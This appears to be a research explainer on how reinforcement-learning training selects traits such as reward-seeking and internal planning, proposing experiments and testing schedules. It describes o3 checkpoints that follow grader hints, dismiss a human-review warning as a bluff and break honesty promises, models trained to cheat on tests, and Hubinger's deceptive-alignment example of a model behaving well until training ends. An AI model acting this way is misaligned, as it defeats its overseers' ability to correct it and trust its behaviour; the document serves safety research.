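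*Physics of RL* also simulates varied environments, with more transfer between similar ones. The simulations place up to 10,000 environments in an abstract space, using three arrangements, and draw the starting rates, skills and learnabilities at random. Reward-seeking still became more common as diversity increased, assuming it gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as direct skills. The post rescales the arrangements to make them comparable, so the critical diversities themselves mean little. The slopes of the lines are the relevant result, and they were similar in all three arrangements.

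### The same comparison at fixed compute

In the post, training continues until nothing changes, so each new environment adds more training. An experimenter with a fixed training budget has to divide it among the $N$ environments. Every rate in the equations is then divided by $N$, so the local skill in each environment takes $N$ times as long to catch up.

This example compares training on one environment with training on 100, using the same starting values and again setting $c = 0.5$ for the habit alone. After 650 units, the model trained on one environment reasons about reward in about 0.5% of attempts, and the model trained on 100 does so in about 98%. After only 13 units, both do so in about 1.04%, so a short experiment would find no effect of diversity even if the theory were correct.

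### Assumptions and objections

The post describes several of its own assumptions as unrealistic. It treats each attempt as either reward-seeking or not, and the tendency to seek reward as a single number per environment. It also assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't make the model better at it when it does think about reward, though in practice a model that has learned to program will program better in both cases. The post notes that reward-seeking would win more easily if this skill carried over to the reward-seeking attempts. It also leaves out penalties on long reasoning, which would work against reward-seeking.

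Commenters raised further problems:

- **Skills have no cost.** If reward-seeking only works on top of a local skill in each environment, training might do better to improve the local skill and skip the extra reasoning. If one general skill could replace a hundred local ones, on the other hand, a cost would favour it however rare it was at first.
- **Other things transfer too.** Arithmetic is useful in many environments and has nothing to do with reward. Good transfer therefore doesn't identify reward-seeking, and varied training might strengthen ordinary reasoning instead.
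- **Thinking about reward may not speed up learning.** It might lead a model to try effective strategies sooner, but a drive specific to the context could make the best strategies more obvious.

The point about arithmetic is the most serious for an experiment. A model trained on many environments will probably reason better in general, so part of what looks like reward-seeking could be a better understanding of the instructions. The experiment needs a measure of reward-seeking that doesn't also rise when the model understands its instructions better.

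### Measuring the pressure on a trait

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses the same question for traits in general. It introduces trait selection decomposition, a formal framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it across reinforcement learning pipelines and models. Apollo Research presents the framework as a shared basis for testing arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

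The term $p(1-p)(a-b)$ in the toy model's first equation is the covariance between reasoning about reward and receiving it. An experimenter can measure the pressure by estimating this covariance from training logs. If 5% of attempts in an environment reason about the grader and earn an average reward of 0.7, while the rest average 0.5, the covariance is $0.05 \times 0.95 \times 0.2 = 0.0095$. The comparison should be between attempts at the same problem, because a model may think about the grader mainly on problems that are unusually easy or hard.

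Covariance captures only the pressure within one environment. Reward-seeking can spread in an environment where it earns nothing extra if it earns more reward elsewhere and the habit transfers. To measure transfer, the experimenter can train on one environment and record how the rate of reward-seeking changes in the others. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, raises a difficulty with changing $p$ or $a$ alone. Removing a model's knowledge of particular training environments would probably make it both less likely to look for a score there and worse at finding one, so $p$ and $a$ would both fall.

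### Teaching o3 different beliefs about its grader

The most direct test is to tell the model in the prompt what earns reward. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* asks the model for a number and adds a hint, which conflicts with the request, about which numbers score well. A late checkpoint from o3's capabilities training followed the hint more often than either an early checkpoint or the released o3. When the hint was labelled as a cost or a loss, the late checkpoint ignored it, so it was not just obeying whatever stood out. By the end of training, the model would decode the hint even from a notoriously hard-to-read esoteric programming language.

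But the checkpoint's reasoning was hard to interpret. When the prompt included a warning that people would review any response that broke the instructions, the checkpoint sometimes reasoned that the warning was a bluff. In the comments, researchers disagreed about whether the checkpoint wanted reward for its own sake. One argued that a model with a hidden long-term goal would have avoided such an obvious hack, and another replied that such a model might reasonably expect no serious consequences.

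Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents rather than putting claims in its prompt. OpenAI, which carried out the study with Apollo Research, says this is because models can be suspicious of claims in their context. The documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks, were written as though some claim were true. They stated only what the grader or someone else preferred, and never showed an AI acting on those preferences, because the model could then have just imitated the behaviour.

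Early attempts changed one belief at a time and failed. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law required list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python. The model concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and wrote list comprehensions. A model that cares only about users could reason similarly about a grader.

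The solution was to set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers some feature of the code and that another authority prefers the opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. If the feature appears in a share $r_1$ of the first copy's answers and a share $r_2$ of the second copy's, the measure is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{r_1}{1-r_1} - \ln\frac{r_2}{1-r_2}$$

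Each term is the log odds of the feature appearing. A positive value means the model follows the grader. Log odds keep changes visible even when rates are near 0% or 100%. The researchers add one to the count of each outcome so that neither logarithm is infinite.

The researchers used three choices in Python code that have no right answer: list comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, which was a control that should carry little weight. The researchers used about 4,600 documents for each authority's preference. To check the method, they trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right authority each time.

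Over o3's capabilities training, the average gap in favour of the grader rose across 14 coding tests, though the size of the trend varied between tests. The gaps between pairs of other authorities stayed flat or changed comparatively little. This difference is the best part of the evidence, because a model that had only become more responsive to planted beliefs should have shown larger gaps for those pairs too.

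Højmark and colleagues also tested a choice that matters more than quotation marks, in which the model can complete its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor to be honest. In one set of documents, the grader rewards task completion and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other set, these preferences are reversed.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Ratio of odds |
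|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 68 |

The late checkpoint already broke promises about 87% of the time before the fine-tuning, so the documents did not teach it to do so. Its rate stayed there when the documents said that the grader rewards completion, and fell when they said the opposite. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level, probably because both made honesty more prominent.

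Reward hacking had a similar effect to further training. A gpt-oss-120b model trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader by a mean of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

These checkpoints had no safety training. A commenter on the forum version of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* expected the leadership's preferences to win after such training, and pointed out that strict company policies on quotation marks are odd things to believe in. More importantly for a test of selection pressure, the early and late checkpoints come from one run and differ in how much reinforcement learning they had, but nobody varied how diverse that training was. The result fits the toy model, in which reward-seeking spreads over time once it has an advantage, but it would also fit many other models.

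### The attempt on Olmo 3

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. The effect did not appear. vigji did the project for a training course and released the code, the documents and all the outputs.

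The toy model suggests several possible explanations. Olmo 3 may have started with too little reasoning about graders for training to amplify. Its environments may also have offered no skill gap, since thinking about the checker adds little to solving a maths problem when a program checks the answer. Or the training may have been too short or too uniform, since a frontier company probably uses far more compute and more kinds of task than an open project does. These are guesses, and comparing o3 with Olmo 3 can't separate them because the two models differ in all these ways.

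RLVR probably changes how Olmo reasons about its situation. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) compares two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model that differ only in that one had about three more weeks of RLVR. The later version mentions about twice as often that it may be under evaluation. A model can recognise a test without wanting to please its grader, but this increase makes "too little training" a weaker explanation by itself.

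The measurement could also have missed an effect. Even in the original study, models often failed to bring up the planted beliefs on some tasks, and a belief the model doesn't use can't change its code. A replication would be more informative if researchers first built a version of Olmo to please the grader and confirmed that the test detects it.

### An experiment with few or many environments

The missing experiment would train the same starting model with the same compute on either a few or many environments, then measure reward-seeking in each resulting model. *Physics of RL* outlines most of what this would require. It proposes building environments in which reasoning about reward gives an advantage, and using supervised fine-tuning to raise the starting rate of that reasoning, so that a small run can find a strategy that might otherwise need training at frontier-company scale. It also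 suggests training on single environments first to see whether the growth curves have the predicted shape.

To create the skill gap, the experimenter could write 100 coding environments in which the grader checks a detail that the request leaves out, such as how to round a number or name a file. The working folder would contain a description of the grading that gives clues. The detail should differ between environments, so that a habit memorised in one doesn't help in the next. No environment should require cheating, because reward hacking alone increased the measured gap in gpt-oss-120b.

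A reasonable design has the following parts:

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Number of environments | 1, 10 or 100 |
| Starting rate of reasoning about reward | 0.1% or 1% of attempts |
| Seeds | Five for each combination |
| Held constant | Starting model, total attempts, total updates, average difficulty |

The sets should be nested within each seed, as in the Sokoban design, and the single environment should differ between seeds. Every condition should have the same number of distinct problems, since a model that sees the same 50 problems repeatedly can memorise them. With 100 environments, this means fewer problems from each.

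A pilot run should determine how long to train. In the toy example, the single-environment model's local skill caught up at 13 units, but reward-seeking took over in the 100-environment model only after several hundred. Stopping when the single-environment reward levels off would be much too early.

The full contrastive test needs six fine-tuned copies of each model for each pair of authorities, one for every combination of three features and two opposite sets of beliefs. The 30 trained models and two starting models would need 192 copies to compare the grader with users, and another 192 to compare users with the leadership as a control. A pilot with one feature and one pair needs only 64. The tests should use coding tasks from outside the training pool, and direct questions should confirm that the copies have absorbed their planted beliefs about equally well.

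The gap between grader and users should rise with the number of environments, while the gap between users and leadership should not. If both rise, the models have probably just become better at acting on what they read. The toy model also makes a more specific prediction, that models starting at 0.1% should need about ten times as many environments as those starting at 1%, so 100 environments at the lower rate should give roughly the same result as 10 at the higher one.

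Two control conditions, each with 100 environments and five seeds, would test the reasons behind the prediction. In the first, the request states everything the grader checks, which removes the skill gap. In the second, the grader checks the same unstated detail in every environment, so the local skill transfers. The toy model predicts little reward-seeking in either condition. If reward-seeking appears in both, diversity may favour it for a reason the toy model omits, such as the variety of graders described in the working folders.

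A larger gap would show that behaviour depends more on beliefs about the grader, but not that the model searches. To test for search, the experimenter can pick transcripts in which the model considers at least two answers and predicts how the grader will score each. The experimenter can then swap the predicted scores in the text, let the model continue from there, and see whether it now chooses the other answer. For comparison, the experimenter should also try an edit of similar length that leaves the scores unchanged. If the model keeps its original choice after the swap, the written comparison may not have influenced that choice, and any search that did would have to be found in the activations.

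## Ordering the training stages and scheduling the tests

A curriculum sets the order of the training environments as well as their number and variety. Two networks trained equally often on the same levels, but in different orders, can end up with different strategies, because the strategy that works first gets more practice. Order also affects when to run the tests, since a strategy used early in training may be gone by the end.

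### Why the first strategy to work has an advantage

In a 2026 post, Geodesic, an AI safety research group, isolates this advantage in a toy model. A learner chooses among a few strategies and has a numerical preference $\theta_i$ for each. The probability $\pi_i$ of choosing a strategy is proportional to $e^{\theta_i}$. If strategy $i$ earns reward $r_i$ and the learner's average reward is $\bar r$, reinforcement learning changes each preference at the rate

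$$\dot\theta_i = \pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

A preference therefore grows faster if its strategy is better than average and if the learner tries it often. When two strategies earn the same reward $r$, only the second factor differs between them, and the ratio of their probabilities changes as follows:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} = (\pi_1 - \pi_2)(r - \bar r)$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever strategy 1 is more common and the learner still sometimes fails, so strategy 1's lead keeps growing. Suppose two strategies always succeed and a third always fails, and the learner starts by using them in 6%, 3% and 91% of attempts. Solving the equations shows that when the learner succeeds 90% of the time, it uses the first strategy in 81% of attempts and the second in 9%. At 99% success, the shares are about 96% and 3%. The ratio between the first two strategies has grown from 2:1 to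 nearly 30:1, even though both earn the same reward.

The size of this effect depends on the update rule. If preferences changed in proportion to $r_i - \bar r$ alone, without the factor $\pi_i$, the ratio would stay at two to one. Geodesic lists other policy representations among the open questions, so the toy model gives a reason to look for order effects in real networks but does not estimate their size.

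A strategy can also gain its lead by chance, because real training estimates each update from a limited number of attempts. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that started with two equally likely strategies often came to strongly favour one of them. Small batches and high learning rates made this more common. One run in each order therefore can't establish an order effect.

A better-rewarded strategy can still take over late in training. In Geodesic's example, an honest strategy earns 0.8 on average, because the learner can solve only 80% of the problems, while a cheat always earns 1. When the average reward is near zero, the honest strategy gains faster if it is more than 1.25 times as common as the cheat. But its advantage over the average shrinks to zero as the average approaches 0.8, while the cheat still earns 0.2 more than average. Once only these two strategies remain, a cheat that starts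 in 1% of attempts reaches half of them after about 270 units of time, and one that starts in 0.1% takes about 2,500. A test during the long honest phase would not show that this change was coming.

In Geodesic's last example, which concerns motives, two patterns of reasoning produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour in new situations. Whichever pattern is more common at the start takes over, and the training curves are identical either way.

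A similar split has appeared in a real language model. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) describes a model with a billion parameters trained on 50 billion tokens (pieces of words). The researchers saved checkpoints during this training and ran reinforcement learning on maths problems starting from each one. When they started after 4 billion tokens, the success rate on grade-school problems rose from about 2% to 18% with the best seed but barely improved with others, even though the training rewards of a good and a bad seed were nearly identical. The differences between seeds disappeared when reinforcement learning started after about 10 billion tokens.

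### When one skill has to come first

An early stage can also make a later strategy possible. *Plan Before Search* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to answer questions that take several searches of Wikipedia. It taught them to refine, which means condensing the retrieved documents into a short summary for later steps, and to plan, which means writing an ordered list of sub-questions before the first search.

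Qian and colleagues tried both orders on Qwen2.5-3B-Base, a small open model. When the model learned to refine first, its training score in the planning stage rose steadily to 0.69. When it went straight to planning, the score reached 0.55 and then collapsed to 0.10. They explain that a model that can't refine has to work from raw documents. It can earn the planning reward superficially for a while, but it can't combine the evidence, and training becomes unstable.

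This is thin evidence for a general rule. The researchers reversed the order on only one model, apparently with one run each way. The reversed run broke down while the model was learning to plan, so the experiment does not compare two completed curricula. Two other models failed even in the favourable order. One model's answers varied too little for it to discover planning, and the other trained normally for about 50 steps before its output became erratic. The plans were also written text that the reward scored directly, by counting words shared between each sub-question and the reasoning that followed, so the experiment does not show whether order affects internal search.

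The models may have needed a suitable starting point rather than a particular sequence of stages. Qian and colleagues trained the other models to imitate 4,500 transcripts from the model that had succeeded. After this short round of training, reinforcement learning on planning worked in every model they tried.

In the maths experiment, an earlier stage also changed the effect of a later one. When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to a checkpoint, the chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts rose. When they first trained the checkpoint on worked solutions to the same problems, that chance fell slightly during reinforcement learning, although single attempts succeeded more often. They suggest that a model has to explore if it has not seen the solutions, but otherwise mostly refines what it knows.

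### A reversal design

For internal planning, the two effects predict opposite results. Narrow training might establish a habit that shuts out planning, or it might teach basic skills on which planning depends. An experimenter can test this by giving networks the same training in different orders. In Sokoban, the narrow stage could use 1,000 levels and the varied stage 900,000:

| Group | First 250 million steps | Second 250 million steps |
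|---|---|---|
| Narrow first | 1,000 levels | 900,000 levels |
| Varied first | 900,000 levels | 1,000 levels |
| Mixed | Half from each set | Half from each set |

Every network trains for 250 million steps on each set, as long as Bush and colleagues trained the agent in which they found plans. Training the larger network, DRC(3,3), with ten seeds per group takes 15 billion steps in total, half as many as the 60-run design. Networks with the same seed should share their initial weights and their levels. The learning rate should stay constant, because lowering it over time, as is usual, would give the first stage more influence in every group.

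The narrow stage needs a pilot run, since the network has to master those levels without forming a plan. Guez and colleagues' networks trained on only 1,000 levels did poorly even on those levels. If that happens again, the experimenter can draw the 1,000 levels from those that a network without memory always solves. The narrow levels will then be easier as well as fewer, so the results will apply to practice on easy, repeated levels.

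All the networks should take the same tests, on the same unseen levels, at the midpoint and at the end. The experimenter might count a group as planning if at least eight of its ten networks pass the causal test and as not planning if at most two do. The end results could then follow any of these patterns:

| Narrow first | Varied first | Mixed | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | Plans | Plans | Order matters little, and planning survives a narrow stage |
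| Plans | No plans | Plans | Planning lasts only while varied levels reward it |
| No plans | Plans | Plans | An early habit shuts out planning |
| No plans | No plans | Plans | Planning needs varied levels throughout |
| Plans | Plans | No plans | Planning needs a stretch without narrow levels |
| No plans | No plans | No plans | The varied training was too short, or the test missed the plans |

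If two groups differ but fall between these cut-offs, the size of the difference still matters. For example, suppose nine narrow-first networks and three varied-first networks have plans. If training order made no difference, the chance of a split at least this large in that direction would be about 1%.

The midpoint results help explain the final ones. If the varied-first networks plan at the midpoint but not at the end, the narrow stage removed the planning. If they never planned, the problem is more likely the test or the training length. The experimenter should also record how many steps on varied levels each network takes to form its first plan. If the narrow-first networks take fewer steps than the varied-first networks, the narrow stage probably taught them something useful, as refining did for the search agent, but if they take more, it delayed their learning to plan.

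If the narrow-first networks never plan, an early habit may have shut planning out, but the networks may also have become worse at learning anything new. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a tendency to overfit early experience that damages later learning. In one experiment, training an agent too much on its first interactions damaged all its later learning. In another, the data such an agent collected were good enough to learn from, but the agent itself couldn't use them. A survey, *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), reports that later researchers have moved from overfitting to more measurable explanations, such as neurons that stop responding and weights that grow too large.

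To separate the two explanations, the experimenter can copy the narrow-first networks at the midpoint and train both the copies and new networks on an unrelated game. If the copies learn the game as fast as the new networks, damage to learning is unlikely to be the reason the narrow-first networks don't plan. More training on varied levels is also worth trying, because in Geodesic's model a better-rewarded strategy eventually wins.

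The opposite result, planning that disappears in a narrow second stage, also has two explanations. The network may have lost the ability to plan, or it may only have stopped using it. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that an ability the model has only stopped using can look completely lost. The experiment used a language model that could follow either of two policies, called Alice and Bob, and rewarded it on one of two sets that contained the same underlying questions. Accuracy rose on the rewarded set and fell to 0% on the other. Training had selected one policy over the other rather than making the model forget the answers, since the questions in both sets were the same.

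For Sokoban, the experimenter can return the networks to varied levels and measure how quickly planning comes back. If planning took 40 million steps to appear the first time and takes 5 million the second, the networks probably kept most of what they needed for it.

With ten seeds per group, the same design can test whether the first objective trained usually persists, as it often did in Brown and Young's single-seed runs, or whether some objectives persist regardless of training order.

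### When planning appears

Researchers have tracked how planning develops in two DRC networks trained on the full 900,000 levels. Taufeeque and colleagues compared success with eight thinking steps and with none at successive points in training. Most of the gain from thinking appeared in the first 70 million steps of training. After about 200 million, the gain held steady on hard levels and slowly fell on medium ones.

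The fall does not necessarily mean the network planned less. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that it got better at detecting when a medium level needed more computation, and so made fewer premature moves without help. Hanna and Corrado's theory of thinking would also predict a smaller benefit as the policy improves. Probing the plans at later checkpoints would help settle this, because they should be shorter or less accurate if the network had stopped planning, but not if it had only become quicker.

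Bush and colleagues probed checkpoints only from the first 50 million of the network's 250 million training steps, saving one every million steps. They trained new probes at each checkpoint because the labels are the network's own future moves, which change as it learns. They also counted how many of 1,000 medium levels the network could solve only when given five thinking steps.

Early in training, the plans became readable and the network became able to improve them during thinking steps. Checkpoints with more readable plans also gained more from thinking, as we would expect if the plans caused the gain. This correlation is weaker evidence than an intervention, because the checkpoints come from one run and almost any two abilities that improve with training will rise together. At 50 million steps, the probes scored somewhat lower than on the finished network, so the plans continued to improve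 slightly after that point.

These results give a rough timetable for networks trained on many levels, but they are of little use for networks trained on 1,000 or 10,000, which are the most likely to plan for a while and then memorise.

### When a strategy fades

Learning from context can emerge during training and later disappear. Chan and colleagues trained transformers that could label characters from context or from memory, and stopped after 500,000 steps, when learning from context still seemed to be lasting. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, repeated the training with the same settings and ran most experiments for 50 million steps. Learning from context peaked and then disappeared, while the training loss kept falling. The network could solve every training sequence from context alone, so the task never required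 it to memorise.

Singh and colleagues then looked for conditions that made the ability last:

- More classes of characters made the decline gentler. With the total fixed at 256,000 images, 12,800 classes of 20 images worked better than 1,600 classes of 160.
- Making some classes moderately more common than others delayed both the rise and the decline, but a stronger imbalance prevented learning from context altogether.
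- Greater depth had no consistent effect.
- A penalty on large weights seemed to stop the decline.

The results on classes suggest that variety can slow memorisation without preventing it. A network trained on more levels may therefore appear to have a permanent planning ability only because the run ended before the ability faded.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) examined what replaces in-context learning when it fades. In a two-layer transformer, the replacement was a hybrid strategy. The network used the label it had memorised for the character, but this worked only if that label appeared somewhere in the context. When the researchers swapped the two labels in the context, the network followed the swapped labels early in training and the memorised ones later. Both strategies were present between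 about 3 million and 20 million training sequences.

The two strategies shared most of the second layer, and the switch between them took place in the first. After the initial stage of learning, replacing a checkpoint's second layer with the one from the end of training hardly changed the network's behaviour. Someone looking only for the second-layer components would therefore still have found them long after the network stopped learning from context. Similarly, finding a known part of the planning mechanism in a late Sokoban checkpoint would not be enough to show that the network still plans with it.

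Fading also occurs with other mechanisms. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* reports it across several tasks, including one in which the usual circuits for learning from context never form. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) offers a general explanation, in which the network is fitting the memorised solution throughout training. It learns the simplest parts of that solution first, and on their own these happen to approximate the general solution. On this account, the general phase is a sign that training is incomplete.

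No one has reported the same decline in a Sokoban planner, and recurrent networks trained by reinforcement learning may behave differently. To check for a decline, experimenters should train at least one network in each condition for several times the planned length. If planning fades in these longer runs, results from the shorter runs apply only to networks trained for the planned length.

### Testing before a model understands its training

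A model that understands its own training creates a different timing problem, because it may behave well for reasons unrelated to having the right objective. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. They propose that it requires a mesa-optimiser that meets three conditions:

1. Its objective extends across parameter updates, so it has a stake in what happens after training next changes it.
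2. It can model the fact that training is selecting it for some base objective, and it has some idea what that objective is.
3. It expects the threat of modification to end, either because training will stop or because of something it does itself.

In one example, a model moves on a grid where reaching corner A earns the reward, but the model's objective is to reach corner B. It plays two training episodes and then three more with no further updates. If it goes to B in training, the update changes its objective, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes and to B afterwards, it reaches B three times. A model that can predict when training ends and how updates would change it therefore does better by its own objective if it goes to A until training ends.

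Once a model consistently behaves as the base objective requires, its rewards no longer depend on its mesa-objective, and training puts little pressure on that objective to change. Hubinger and colleagues describe the objective as "crystallizing". The outcome may therefore depend on whether the model comes to understand the base objective before training updates bring its own objective into line. An early test can detect the mesa-objective while it still shows in behaviour.

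How early the tests need to run depends on the system. A Sokoban network's only input is the board, which doesn't describe how the network was trained, so the argument gives no reason to distrust its behaviour late in training. A language model can read about training methods in its pretraining text, so it may partly meet the second condition before reinforcement learning starts. The late o3 checkpoint, whose behaviour shifted with its beliefs about the grader, had at least some of the necessary understanding, though that study did not test for the other two conditions. Early tests of language models are therefore useful if they run before long reinforcement learning could produce objectives that outlast an episode.

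Early tests also give false alarms. Hubinger and colleagues expect mesa-optimisers to become competent at pursuing proxies first and perhaps properly aligned later, because pursuing the base objective requires more parts to be working. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) gives an example in which the best policy is to seek a piece of cheese, but stopping training at one early checkpoint would have left a policy that pursued something else. An experimenter who rejected the curriculum because of that checkpoint would have misjudged the policy it eventually produced.

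An early pass isn't conclusive either, because the model may not yet be able to model its training, or a cheat may still be too rare to notice. Late tests are also needed, and they should include situations unlike those in training, because Hubinger and colleagues expect a deceptively aligned model to reveal itself only at random or when it has evidence that training is over. They add that a model that can't tell whether training is over may still do best by randomising. In their grid example, a model that doesn't know which episode it is in should go to B about 61% of the time. A single trial would miss such a model 39% of the time, but the chance that five trials would all miss it is less than 1%. Catching a model that waited for rarer opportunities would take more trials.

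Suppose an early test finds a proxy goal and a late test finds the intended one. Training may have corrected the objective, or the model may have learned to hide the proxy. Both would produce the same behaviour, so the experimenter should save checkpoints between the tests and look for when the model's plans changed. If the plans still lead to the proxy after the behaviour has improved, training has not fully corrected the objective.

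### A schedule

Pilot runs come first, and they have to be long enough to reach the likely failures. One of Qian and colleagues' models trained normally for about 50 steps before it broke down. Another run collapsed at about step 90 when the researchers removed a cap on the planning reward, because the model had learned to copy its plan word for word into its reasoning. A 40-step pilot would have missed both failures. For Sokoban, 70 million steps should be enough to see whether planning starts, but not whether it lasts.

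In the main runs, checkpoints should be closest together at the beginning, when planning develops fastest. A reasonable spacing is every million steps up to 50 million, every 10 million up to 200 million, and every 50 million up to 500 million, for 71 checkpoints in total. At four bytes per parameter, a DRC(3,3) checkpoint takes about 5 megabytes, so the 60-run experiment would need only about 22 gigabytes of storage. In the reversal design, the close spacing should start again when the levels change.

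Testing a checkpoint takes more compute than saving it. Bush and colleagues' probes need 1,500 episodes at each checkpoint, and measuring the gain from thinking on 1,000 levels takes another 2,000. With a limit of 120 moves per episode, the two tests take at most 420,000 steps per checkpoint, or less than 0.1% of a 500-million-step run. Testing all 71 checkpoints this way would add about 6% to the run's steps. A full set of interventions on three layers, with five trained and five random probes, takes 12,000 episodes, so it makes sense to run it only at the midpoint, the end and any checkpoint where the probe results or the gain from thinking change suddenly.

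Language models need tests at more stages. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) finds that the effects of pretraining data on a model's alignment weaken during later training but do not disappear, which is a reason to measure them before that training begins. Geodesic Research argues that misalignment that develops during reinforcement learning for capabilities may be hard to remove afterwards, so there is also reason to test before training ends.

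The test just before reinforcement learning should estimate how often the model already uses each strategy, since rare strategies can become more common during training. A 95% chance of seeing a strategy at least once requires about 300 attempts if the model uses it 1% of the time, and about 3,000 if it uses it 0.1% of the time. During reinforcement learning, counting how often the model's reasoning mentions the grader takes little enough compute to do at every checkpoint. The full contrastive test needs six fine-tuned copies of the model for each pair of authorities, so it should be run only at the start, at the end and after sudden changes.

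| When | Question | Cost | Possible decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot runs | Does the system learn the task, and do the tests find a known plan? | A few shortened runs | Change the reward, the tests or the length of training |
| After pretraining | Which goals and habits does the model already have? | Prompted tests and one full contrastive test | Change the pretraining data, or keep the result as a baseline |
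| Just before reinforcement learning | Which strategies could training amplify? | 300 to 3,000 attempts per task | Start from another checkpoint, or add examples of a missing skill |
| During reinforcement learning | When does search or a new objective appear, and does it last? | Cheap measures at every checkpoint, full tests after sudden changes | Continue, pause, or return to an earlier checkpoint |
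| After every change of environments | Did the change add or remove a strategy, or only hide it? | The same tests before and after, on old and new environments | Keep the change, reverse it, or mix the old environments back in |
| Before release | Does the finished model pursue the intended goal in unfamiliar situations? | Every test, with many repeats | Release, restrict, retrain or withhold |

A small controller has no pretraining stage, so its schedule starts with the pilot and goes straight to checkpoints. If no one will deploy the controller, the last row becomes the experiment's final measurement.

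The experimenter should write down in advance which result leads to which decision. For example, the rule might be to pause training if the rate of reasoning about the grader doubles between two checkpoints, and to resume only after a full contrastive test. Returning to an earlier checkpoint is also a form of selection. If the experimenter keeps going back until a model passes a test, that model may simply have problems the test can't detect. The experimenter should therefore keep some of the release tests out of earlier decisions.

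## Reading the results and catching false conclusions

Suppose an experimenter has finished the 60 Sokoban runs and tested every network. Nobody has run this experiment, so the results below are invented, but the calculations would be the same with real data.

### An invented result

Each network's plan score is the percentage of edits to its plan that change its route as intended, minus the percentage for random edits of the same size. A network passes if it scores at least 30. The table gives invented averages for ten networks, with the number that pass in brackets.

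| Network | 1,000 levels | 10,000 levels | 900,000 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,1) | 6 (0) | 14 (2) | 46 (8) |
| DRC(3,3) | 12 (1) | 48 (8) | 60 (10) |

A main effect is the average difference one factor makes. Across both networks, the average score is $(6+12)/2 = 9$ with 1,000 levels and $(46+60)/2 = 53$ with 900,000, so the main effect of adding levels is 44 points. The main effect of network size is 18 points, because DRC(3,3) averages 40 over the three columns and DRC(1,1) averages 22.

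An interaction is a difference between differences. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 levels raises the larger network's score by 36 points and the smaller network's by 8, so the interaction is 28 points. The main effect of 18 points poorly describes the effect of network size, because the two networks differ by 6 points at 1,000 levels, 34 at 10,000 and 14 at 900,000.

The 12 networks that share a seed also share their sets of levels, so they aren't 12 independent results. It is safer to calculate each effect once per seed and see how much the five estimates vary. If their standard deviation is $s$, the 95% confidence interval is their mean plus or minus $2.78\,s/\sqrt{5}$.

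| Invented effect | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 900,000 levels | 38 | 51 | 40 | 47 | 44 | 44 | 37 to 51 |
| Interaction | 10 | 45 | 31 | 22 | 32 | 28 | 12 to 44 |

Averages can also hide differences between networks. The ten DRC(1,1) networks average 14 at 10,000 levels. That could mean all ten have weak plans, or that two score 50 and eight score 5, which would suggest a threshold that some seeds cross and others don't. The experimenter should plot each network's score to distinguish these cases.

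The experimenter also has to name the main comparison in advance. Three layers, two kinds of plan and two sets of test levels give 12 scores to choose from. If there were no real effect and the scores were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one reaching the usual 5% significance level.

### The same result at equal skill

Networks trained on more levels usually play better, and better players may have more readable plans regardless of what they trained on. A sign of this problem is a correlation between plan scores and success rates among networks trained on the same number of levels.

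The remedy is to compare controllers of equal skill. For each network trained on 1,000 levels, the experimenter finds its counterparts with the same seed, size and thinking cost, and takes the first checkpoint at which each counterpart solves the same share of unseen levels. Here are two invented outcomes, averaged over both network sizes:

| | 1,000 levels | 10,000 levels | 900,000 levels | Effect and 95% interval |
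|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of training | 9 | 31 | 53 | 44 (37 to 51) |
| Equal skill, outcome A | 9 | 22 | 35 | 26 (18 to 34) |
| Equal skill, outcome B | 9 | 10 | 11 | 2 (−4 to 8) |

In outcome A, varied training adds 26 points that skill doesn't account for. This supports selection for internal plans, but to support selection for search, the networks that pass must also compare routes. Suppose 24 of the 29 do, judging by whether both routes stay active when the experimenter cuts the connections between them. Suppose also that only one of the ten networks trained on easy levels has a plan. Selection for search would then be the best explanation.

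In outcome B, skill alone explains the pattern. Networks that solve the same share of levels have about the same plan score, however many levels they trained on. Planning may still matter, because it may be what makes the networks skilful. If so, matching them on skill removes part of the effect the experimenter wants to measure. Erasing the plans would help to settle this, since success should fall most in the networks that depend on them.

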